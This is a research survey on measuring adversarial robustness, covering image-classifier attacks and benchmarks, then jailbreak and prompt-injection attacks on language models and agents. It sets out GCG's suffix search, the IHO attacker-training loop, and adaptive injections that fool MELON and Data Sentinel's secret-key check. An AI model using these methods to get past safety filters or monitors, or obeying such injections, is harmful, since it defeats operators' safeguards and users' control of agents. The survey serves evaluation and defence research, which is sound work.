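Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct label. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it lowers the runner-up's probability from about 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient also becomes zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. A defence can therefore look robust just because its logits are large.

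Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The numerator is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct one, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After the logits are multiplied by 100, it is (300 − 500)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. Any common factor cancels, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only when the classifier gives a wrong label. AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator, in which the factor also cancels.

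The choice of loss can decide the result. One defence by Pang and colleagues still classified 89.48% of pictures correctly under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but none under the targeted DLR attack. FAB and Square Attack also do poorly on some models. On at least one model, FAB left accuracy 59 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did, and Square Attack left it 70 points higher. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best. For every model, at least one of the four worked well, so there is good reason to run them all.

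Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, without tailoring it to individual defences. For all but one of 49 models without random components, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

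### RobustBench and its leading scores

A standard attack is most useful when someone runs it on many defences and publishes the results together. *RobustBench* does this independently of the defences' developers, who must describe their method publicly and share their trained model. Its ranking also takes attacks other than AutoAttack into account. If one reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy.

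In spring 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 73.71% of pictures correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic pictures. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the attacks lower its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Under the same attacks, an undefended classifier scores 0%, the PGD-trained model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, and the 2021 leader scored 66.56%.

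This progress is real, but it has slowed or stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on this leaderboard, all from 2018 to 2024. The top score may have stalled because the remaining errors are hard to remove or because researchers have moved to other problems, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

Bunzel also measured how much the defences reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. The models on this leaderboard were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or similar design. Even the ten most robust were on average almost six points less accurate than the best undefended classifier.

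### What made a standard possible

The cap on pixel changes gives every tester the same set of permitted inputs and gives the projection step in PGD a definite boundary. It also keeps the correct label unambiguous, so a program can check without a human judge whether an attack succeeded.

The attacks also need a differentiable loss. Colour values can change by small amounts, and in most classifiers the loss changes smoothly with them, so one general method can work against very different networks.

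Finally, the test takes little computing time. AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per picture, and each later attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Some researchers still shorten the test. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test pictures and left out FAB. These shortcuts gave scores about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. This small error would be enough to change the order of some neighbouring entries.

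Attempts to build an equivalent for language models have to manage without most of these conditions.

### Where the standard stops working

Many image defences don't meet the conditions either. *RobustBench* excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop while classifying. It argues that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It accepts that excluding them may bias the leaderboard, because including them would make the ranking unreliable.

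Randomness makes even a defence's score hard to define, because the classifier may get the same picture right once and wrong the next time. Tramèr and colleagues broke one defence that misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted them repeatedly. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who sends the same picture 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one error. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences by averaging over 20 gradients at each step, and found lower accuracy than reported in all nine of their tests. But such averaging is not always enough. Randomised smoothing is a special case, because its claims rest on a proof.

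Some defences alter each picture or the model itself at test time. PixelDefend, for example, searches for a cleaner version of a picture before classifying it. Tracing a gradient through such a process takes a great deal of computation or is impossible, so a tester usually has to design an attack by hand.

Even a defence that meets RobustBench's conditions may happen to resist the four attacks in AutoAttack better than other attacks. Its designer could also tune it to do so, since the test is public. The table gives the accuracy of some listed defences under AutoAttack and under a further attack.

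| Defence | Pictures | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% |

These gaps are smaller than those of 2018, but they affect the ranking. MeanSparse is an addition to the model that now leads the CIFAR-10 table. It raises that model's score by more than 1.5 points under AutoAttack but lowers it slightly under an adapted attack. Bunzel, relying on the AutoAttack figures, names MeanSparse as the most robust model. Stable Neural ODE also builds on an existing defence, which scores 66.56%. It appears to improve on that score by almost five points under AutoAttack, but to fall more than two points below it under a further attack that uses pictures made to fool the original defence. These results don't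 prove that anyone tuned a defence to the benchmark.

AutoAttack has a warning for such cases, based on one of the signs of hidden gradients. It appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. RobustBench's creators added it after k-Winners-Take-All, a defence for which the difference was more than 10 points. RobustBench's current leaderboard marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for that defence and for Stable Neural ODE, but not for MeanSparse.

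Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which seems to conflict with AutoAttack's success. The case of k-Winners-Take-All supports both sides. Its designers had reported 52.4% for the model on the leaderboard, and AutoAttack showed without any tailoring that this was too high. But AutoAttack still overestimated the defence's robustness, and someone found the lower figure only after noticing that Square Attack was doing unusually well and running it 30 times instead of once. A poor score on AutoAttack is therefore strong evidence against a defence, while a good score is better evidence for ordinary adversarial training, which researchers have attacked for years, than for a new mechanism that nobody has tried to break.

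The scores also apply only to attacks within the stated limit. RobustBench warns that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where attackers aren't restricted to small changes in every pixel. It suggests that a future leaderboard could cover adversarial patches, which alter one part of a picture as much as the attacker likes.

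## Choosing attacks for language models, where no standard exists

Language models have no counterpart to AutoAttack. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) noted this gap for jailbreaks and proposed a candidate to fill it in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. For now, each tester chooses which attacks to run, and that choice can determine which of two defences looks better.

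### Why the image method doesn't carry over

PGD can raise a pixel's colour value from 103 to 105 to increase the loss slightly. A prompt consists of tokens, and an attacker can't change a token such as "cat" by a small amount. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient usually produces a list that doesn't match any token, so the attacker can't type it into a prompt.

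Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It adds a suffix *s* of 20 tokens to a forbidden request *x* and tries to make the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase *y*, such as "Sure, here is". The loss is

$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

and the attack lowers it as follows:

1. Fill the suffix with arbitrary tokens.
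2. Compute the gradient, which gives a shortlist of promising replacements for each position.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix, each with one token swapped for a random choice from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Return to step 2, until the attack has taken 500 steps.

GCG therefore needs 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations of the model, plus 500 gradients, to find one suffix for one request. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to show why researchers often test on so few requests. A list of 100 requests would take 25.6 million evaluations of a model with billions of weights. AutoAttack needs at most a few thousand per picture, usually on a much smaller network. Even with 256,000 evaluations, GCG tries only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, because Llama 2's vocabulary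 of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

GCG's default settings may waste compute. In one test by Beyer and colleagues, the attack found a working prompt for 91% of requests to a Llama 2 model within 250 steps.

A bigger problem is that GCG's loss doesn't measure harm. When PGD raises an image classifier's loss far enough, the classifier gives a wrong label. But a language model can write "Sure, here is" and then refuse. It can also be unlikely to write the phrase for reasons unrelated to safety. Beyer and colleagues asked several models for a harmless blog post and measured how likely each was to begin with "Sure, here's". Many of the safety-trained models gave the phrase an extremely low probability, probably because their training had included similar phrases. GCG would have difficulty breaking such a model even if other attacks worked.

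GCG also needs the model's weights, which the developers of the most capable models don't release. And it can't compute a gradient through a separate filter that replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal.

Finally, people keep finding attacks that automated searches miss. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 19 attacks on 49 models. The most successful, with an average ASR of 24%, combined a random search with a human-designed prompt template. AIM, a role-play prompt that users had shared online, came second (15%), and a method that rewrites the request in the past tense came third (13%). People came up with the ideas behind all three. The comparison may be unfair to some of the other attacks, because a fairly small model wrote their prompts.

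### Fixed lists and shared benchmarks

The easiest option is to use a public benchmark. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, along with a collection of jailbreak prompts. HarmBench has several hundred requests and code for 18 attacks. AgentDojo tests prompt injection against an agent that works with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts. It uses ordinary code to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether the agent still completed the user's.

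Anyone can rerun a fixed list of attacks and get a comparable result, and a defence that fails on old attacks needs no further testing. But a fixed list can rank defences in the wrong order, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* shows. Of seven existing defences for a small Qwen model, a filter called PIGuard did best against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, with an average attack success rate of 3.3%, compared with 33.3% for the undefended model. PIGuard did worst against six attacks whose wording was revised in response to the agent's behaviour. Their success rate was 33.8%, slightly above the 32.1% for no defence. The fixed and revised attacks used different sets of cases, but every defence faced the same cases within each set.

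Many lists of requests are also too short to tell similar defences apart. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 out of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers have used only 40 or 50 requests, and authors often don't explain how they picked them. Most requests are short, in English and similarly worded. Beyer and colleagues think this lack of variety helps to explain why translating a request or changing its tense can get it past a model's safety training. They acknowledge that short lists let university researchers try ideas quickly, and that 50 requests are enough when the effect is large.

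### Toolkits

A toolkit supplies code for many attacks, so a tester can change one part of an experiment and keep the rest the same. Shen and colleagues built the toolkit PandaGuard for their comparison. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) focuses on correcting errors in existing code and recording how much computation each attack uses. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of defences of the three.

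| Toolkit | Attacks | Separate defences | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversariaLLM | 12 | None yet | 13 |
| PandaGuard | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 29 | 19 |

Two authors who use the same toolkit may still choose different attacks. PandaGuard and TeleAI-Safety come with benchmarks that specify the attacks, but running a whole collection of attacks takes a lot of compute. The PandaGuard benchmark processed more than three billion tokens.

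A toolkit's creators also have to decide how strong to make the attacks. In many attacks, a second language model writes and revises the prompts. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for this throughout, so that no method could score higher just because a better model wrote its prompts. This makes the methods easier to compare, but readers can learn little from the results about an attacker who uses a far more capable model.

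A toolkit may not fit the defence either. *AdversariaLLM* currently works only with models whose weights are public, and it is designed for defences that are part of the model. It doesn't directly support defences added around the model, such as SmoothLLM, which sends the model several altered copies of each prompt.

Many researchers still write their own code. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to toolkits that are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated, and to a lack of academic credit for maintaining them. *AdversariaLLM*, itself a framework, cites nine earlier ones and calls the field fragmented.

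### Suites that authors assemble themselves

Authors who want attacks suited to their own defence can assemble a suite, such as the six attacks in the PIGuard comparison. TAP, Strategy and Genetic Search repeatedly rewrite an injection and keep the versions that work best. AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith train an attacker model by rewarding it for successful injections. All six need only black-box access and, unlike a fixed list of attacks, use feedback from the defended agent.

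The paper's own defence, RETA, trains an agent to check each action against the user's task. Its average ASR across the six attacks was 2.9%, far below that of the other defences. But an attacker can try all six. Each attack was run on the same 40 cases, so the average corresponds to seven successes in 240 runs. Genetic Search alone succeeded on three cases. Such an attacker would therefore have succeeded on between three and seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%, depending on how many of the successes were on the same cases.

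Running the six attacks on all 420 cases would have cost too much, so the paper used 40. It also used small models to generate some of the attacks. TAP's prompts, for instance, came from a model with four billion weights.

The main weakness of such a suite is that researchers choose the attacks used to test their own defence. Even if they choose conscientiously, the next team will pick different attacks or run the same ones with different settings, so the results won't be comparable.

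### The same attack, run differently

Agreeing on an attack's name wouldn't be enough to make results comparable. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the same undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 100 HarmBench requests. They changed only details that a paper might not mention:

| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's message format | 85% |
| Meta's message format | 77% |
| Meta's format, with the token filter from a popular GCG program | 78% |
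| Meta's format, with non-English characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| Meta's format, with the weights stored less precisely | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The message format is the hidden text that marks where each turn begins and ends. A system message contains the developer's standing instructions. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, but two competent researchers could report 85% and 71% for the same model. If one of them had also added a useless defence, the defence would appear to have stopped some of the attacks.

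Omitting a single token can make an attack less successful. Llama 2 begins every reply with a token that represents a space. If the tester's code leaves it out, GCG also has to make the model skip the space. In one experiment, this mistake cut GCG's attack success rate after 250 steps from 91% to 63%.

Other errors make an attack look better than it is. GCG works with tokens, but a user can only type text, which the system then splits into tokens. Suppose GCG finds a suffix that starts with "flower" and the request before it ends with "sun". The system may merge the two into the single token "sunflower", so the sequence that GCG tested never reaches the model. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for such mismatches, whereas earlier programs checked only the suffix. In 3,000 GCG runs, the stricter check rejected about 2% more candidates, and 94% of the runs contained at least one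 of these extra rejections.

A model's answers can vary with the code that runs it, even when the model always picks the most probable next token. With the usual software, processing prompts of different lengths together can change the answers by more than rounding errors would explain. Only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers in a batch matched its answers to the same prompts run singly. A corrected version of the software raised this to 71%.

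Much of this evidence comes from one group at the Technical University of Munich, which also develops *AdversariaLLM*. The group has published its code, so others can check the errors it describes.

### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

Limbach and colleagues want to replace this variety with one method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), that a tester can run unchanged on almost any defence. They began with six requirements and argued that no earlier attack met them all.

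| Requirement | Meaning | An attack that falls short, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It needs only the target's answers | GCG needs the weights |
| Efficiency | It needs little computation | GCG searches afresh for each request |
| Transferability | It works on new requests and new models | GCG's suffixes often fail on other models |
| Adaptability | It adjusts to the target's responses | AmpleGCG learns from old suffixes and then stays fixed |
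| Applicability | It needs little human work and few queries | Jailbreak-R1 needs a complicated training process |
| Harmfulness | It gets seriously harmful answers, and more computation improves it | Best-of-N only scrambles the request at random and tries again |

"Adaptability" here is a weaker condition than it may sound. Limbach and colleagues distinguish an *adaptive* attack, which a person designs against a particular defence, from an *adapting* attack such as IHO, which adjusts automatically.

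IHO's attacker is a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in gradually. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it doesn't have to write from left to right. It can therefore start from the beginning of a harmful answer and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. An existing attack called Inpainting does this with an untrained attacker. IHO adds a training loop:

1. The attacker writes many prompts of 32 tokens for each forbidden request.
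2. The target model answers them, behind whatever filters it has.
3. A judge model called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very harmful).
4. For each request, the program pairs the highest-scoring 3% of prompts with the lowest-scoring 3%. It uses a high-scoring prompt only if its score is at least 0.35.
5. The attacker trains on these pairs and then writes a new batch of prompts. The whole loop runs six times.

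The training method is direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer. For a better prompt *p⁺* and a worse one *p⁻*, its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p^{+})}{\pi_0(p^{+})} - \log\frac{\pi(p^{-})}{\pi_0(p^{-})}\right]\right)$$

where *π* is the probability that the attacker now gives a prompt, *π₀* is the probability before training, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant *β* controls how strongly the training holds the attacker to its starting point. The loss begins at log 2, or about 0.69. With *β* at 0.1, it falls to about 0.63 once the attacker is twice as likely to write the better prompt and half as likely to write the worse one. The formula uses only the attacker's own probabilities and the ranking of the prompts, so no gradient has to pass through the target, its filter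 or the judge.

The judge's score is still only a proxy for harm. Limbach and colleagues also applied the loop to PAIR, an attack in which an ordinary language model revises its prompts after each refusal. Against one defence, the average score rose but the ASR fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which produced slightly harmful answers more often and very harmful ones less often.

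### How IHO performed

Limbach and colleagues used 60 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests to train the attacker and the other 40 to test it, splitting each category six to four. Every attack could draw 512 answers from the target for each request, except a standard version of PAIR, which used fewer. An attack succeeded if StrongREJECT scored at least one answer above 0.8.

The targets included models with three kinds of safety training. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, so it often writes nonsense instead. Latent adversarial training (LAT) and continuous adversarial training (CAT) train a model to resist attacks by disturbing its internal numbers, which takes less computation than searching for real prompts. Two targets also had a filter that checked both prompts and answers. The table gives the results on the 40 unseen requests.

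| Target | GCG | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 80% (GCG) | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 88% (Jailbreak-R1) | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with filter | Can't run | 55% (Jailbreak-R1) | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 72% (Best-of-N) | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 25% (Inpainting) | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and filter | Can't run | 20% (Inpainting) | 57% |
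| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 10% | 38% (Jailbreak-R1) | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B with CAT | 0% | 45% (Jailbreak-R1) | 53% |

IHO came first in every row, although it led Jailbreak-R1 by only three requests out of 40 against both LAT and CAT. On the 60 training requests, it also led against all five defended targets, but it tied with Best-of-N on undefended Llama 3 and lost to Jailbreak-R1 on undefended Qwen 7B, 87% to 92%.

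The results also show that the choice of attack can change which defence looks better. Two of the defences, circuit breakers and LAT, protect the same Llama 3 model. Of the 100 requests, GCG succeeded on none against circuit breakers and 10 against LAT, while Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15 and 28 respectively. A tester using either attack would have preferred circuit breakers. A tester using IHO would have preferred LAT, because IHO succeeded on about 66 requests against circuit breakers and 51 against LAT.

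Some of IHO's advantage may come from how Limbach and colleagues set up the comparison. The limit of 512 answers appears to leave out IHO's training, which used another 1,536 answers for each training request, according to its listed settings. To hold PAIR to the same limit, the researchers ran 512 attempts in parallel and cut its rounds of revision from three to one, which largely removed its ability to learn from refusals.

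StrongREJECT also had two roles, training the attacker and scoring the results. When HarmBench's judge scored the unseen requests instead, IHO still did better than Inpainting on most targets, but its lead against circuit breakers shrank from 47 percentage points to 10. A human check of some answers also lowered the success rates, but IHO stayed ahead.

The most realistic test was on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind a filter whose design its developer hasn't disclosed. With 128 attempts per request, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% of requests and Inpainting on 27.5%. IHO succeeded on 85% after training against GLM, and on 92.5% after training only against Qwen 32B. Limbach and colleagues suggest that training against Qwen worked better because attacks on it succeeded more often, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from.

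An attacker trained on one model doesn't always work well against another. One trained on a weak model did poorly against much stronger models, and vice versa. A tester would therefore often have to train IHO again for each defence, which takes tens of thousands of queries and may be impossible on a commercial service. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during early experiments, even though they had permission for red-teaming, and they avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

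IHO also covers a narrow range of attacks. Thirty-two tokens are roughly two dozen English words, too few for an elaborate role-play. The experiments used single messages, so they didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation. They didn't test prompt injection either. Unlike AutoAttack, IHO is a single method, so a defence that happened to resist it wouldn't be tested against another.

### The dispute over a common attack

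Supporters of a standard attack want it as a minimum test. Limbach and colleagues hope it will make results more reliable, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. It would also save work. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers who want a fair comparison now often have to rerun every rival method in their own set-up.

A standard test might lead developers to fit their defences to it, as has already happened with GCG. HarmBench introduced a defence called R2D2, which was trained on GCG's attacks. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 also held up fairly well against other attacks that try to elicit the same opening phrase from the model. But it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on that phrase.

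*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a more mixed result for prompt injection, from adding attacks generated by RL-Hammer to a defence's training data. Unfamiliar fixed attacks had an average attack success rate of 19.6%, compared with 33.3% for the undefended model. But the success rate of one family of unfamiliar attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, because RL-Hammer had mostly produced variations on two templates. A developer who looked only at RL-Hammer's own success rate would have missed this increase.

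IHO is less exposed to this problem than a fixed list because it can train again on each new defence. It is still somewhat exposed, because Limbach and colleagues are making the code and trained attackers public, and many of the sample prompts they printed have a similar form, which a developer could learn to block.

A general attack may also miss flaws peculiar to one defence. Data Sentinel, for example, instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key, and treats a missing key as a sign that the incoming text has hijacked the model. Someone who knows this can write an injection that tells the model to finish its usual security routine first, so that the key still appears and the detector raises no alarm. A general attack might find this trick by chance, but a person who has read the design can work it out directly. Tramèr and colleagues made the same argument about image defences when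 they said that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Limbach and colleagues accept that stronger attacks than theirs exist, and give the re-test by Nasr and colleagues as an example.

Both worries are good reasons not to treat passing a common attack as proof of security, but they are weaker reasons to do without one. Developers already fit defences to GCG and to old lists of prompts, and the lack of a standard makes this harder to notice. If a defence fails the common attack, its developers can't dismiss the result by calling the test unusual, and if it passes, someone still has to study its design and attack it by hand.

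Beyer and colleagues also describe a more relaxed view, that a field can advance without good measurements. Image generators improved quickly even though researchers criticised the usual ways of scoring them. But people could see the pictures getting better, whereas a defence's weakness goes unnoticed until someone finds an attack that exploits it.

Rando and colleagues propose starting with smaller problems that researchers can define exactly, such as jailbreaks that add only a prefix of fixed length. IHO's test already fixes the length of the prompt, the list of requests and the number of attempts, but it still relies on a judge model to recognise harm. In AgentDojo, program code checks whether an attack succeeded, but the attacker's text has no natural limit. A formal problem for language models could combine a length limit with a goal that code can check.

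The usual objection is that such a problem leaves out the real threat. Attackers can write long stories, switch languages or spread a request over several messages, and people seem to be especially good at inventing such attacks. Beyer and colleagues want tests to move towards realistic conversations of varying length and style. They also observe that adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where the standard problem is small and precise, remain "largely unsolved" after a decade of work.

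That history can support either side, since a small problem at least lets researchers measure their progress. But a company about to release a chatbot can't wait for the theory. It needs to know what people will be able to do with the system, including everything a 32-token limit would exclude.

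## Adapting the attack to the defence

Since 2025, several teams have re-tested defences for language models, using attacks adapted to each one. These re-tests have overturned published results, much as those of 2018 and 2020 did for image classifiers.

### Building an adaptive attack

According to Nasr and colleagues, most adaptive attacks on language models share the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. A tester also has to prepare the loop and decide when to stop it, so the whole procedure has four stages:

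1. Find out what the defence relies on. A perplexity filter, for instance, relies on attacks looking like gibberish. Tramèr and colleagues argued that a defence's code is a better guide to this than the paper describing it.
2. Choose an objective that includes defeating the defence. A prompt that gets past a filter but produces nothing harmful is a failure, and so is a harmful prompt that the filter blocks.
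3. Run the loop. Propose some attacks, score how close each one comes to the objective, select the most promising and use them to produce the next batch.
4. Raise the budget until the success rate levels off.

MELON, for example, protects AI agents against prompt injection by running the agent twice. The first run is normal, but in the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise whatever the agent's tools returned the first time, such as emails or web pages. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the emails or web pages and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

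MELON therefore relies on planted instructions having the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues first attacked it with an automated search that had no information about the defence. The search still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because it found, by chance, instructions that worked only in the first run. The researchers then added a description of how MELON works to the search. It quickly produced conditional instructions, which have the agent behave innocently whenever its task is to write a summary. The success rate rose to 95%, and the median successful attack took 13 queries, compared with 14 when the model had no defence.

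The loop works less well if the score records only success or failure, because the search then can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, and gave both the grade and the target's response to the model that wrote the next attempts.

Testers also can't easily tell when the results have levelled off. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but separate runs varied a lot, so a new run might have succeeded where the first got stuck. Against Data Sentinel, the defence with the secret key, a different automated attack made almost no progress at first, and a tester who stopped then would have reported a strong defence. The automated attack later found a few partial successes and rapidly refined them into an attack that exploited the details of the mechanism.

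### The re-test of twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published their re-test in October 2025. The paper by Nasr and colleagues later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. It covers twelve defences in four families: three that add instructions to the prompt, three that train the model on known attacks, four filters and two hidden checks. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

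- **Gradients.** They ran GCG, but only against one defence, because they consider gradient methods unreliable for language models.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model with no safety training wrote an attack, saw the response and its score, and revised the attack over five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each case, and training then made its more successful behaviour more likely. The attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
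- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attacks at a time, based on earlier attempts and their scores. The program kept a pool of good attacks that differed in length and style, so that the search wouldn't settle on one idea too early.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The table covers the eight defences the researchers tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections, and the other rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

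| Defence | Family | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% as first reported, 5% in the re-test | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
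| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better. RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke it on 98% of requests and GCG on 96%. Circuit breakers failed on every request. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, but the attacker made the model print a chosen phrase in every case. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. In the re-test, attacks got past it every time and made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

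Many injections succeeded because they looked like part of the user's task. For example, an injection might present the attacker's action as a routine step that the agent has to complete before it can answer. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help if the agent treats the attacker's action as part of that request. Ordinary office documents are also full of such instructions, so a filter can't block them all without blocking legitimate work. The two filters that best stopped the fixed attack already cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

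The trained models' failure also has a precedent. Image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step, as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD, gave meaningful protection.

### Why the new figures don't rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. They mostly followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to succeed.

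PIGuard has the lowest search result in the table, at 71%, but this doesn't show that it is the best of the eight defences. It did worst of seven existing defences against the adaptive attacks in the RETA comparison, though that test used different models and attacks. PIGuard's result also came with a large drop in completed tasks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

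Adaptive testing makes defences hard to compare. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, compares several defences under adaptive attacks. It optimises each attack against one defence and uses it only on that defence, so two defences may face different attacks. If attacks succeed less often against one defence, that defence may be stronger, or the search may have found a weaker attack.

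Many authors adapt attacks only to their own defence. *RATION* (2026) proposes an access-control system for agents and tests it with two attacks that can each run the agent up to 200 times per task. It tests rival defences only with the benchmark's ready-made attacks, and acknowledges that this may underestimate how vulnerable they are, which would bias the comparison in the rivals' favour.

### People against automated attackers

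In each of the contest's 40 challenges, contestants wrote text that an AI agent would come across while working on a task for someone else, and tried to make the agent do something harmful. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was present. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the injected text, which rewarded contestants for shortening attacks that already worked.

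The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded on all of them. The contestants also needed fewer queries overall.

This comparison favours the people, because many contestants worked independently on each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. The result is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical expert does.

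The contest's average success rates are even harder to interpret. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent that much easier to attack. Contestants differed greatly in skill, and anyone could submit the same bad idea repeatedly, so the average partly reflects who entered each challenge.

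Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep using human red-teamers and give them full details of the defence. They advise academics to release their defence in a form that others can easily query and to spend some time attacking it by hand themselves, since its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

### Other re-tests

A few months before the twelve-defence study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) re-tested eight defences for AI agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They designed an attack for each defence and got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

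*AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of test by generating injections for a given agent and defence. Five defences had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks close to zero on an agent that used GPT-4o mini. The generated attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which enforces its limits in code outside the model.

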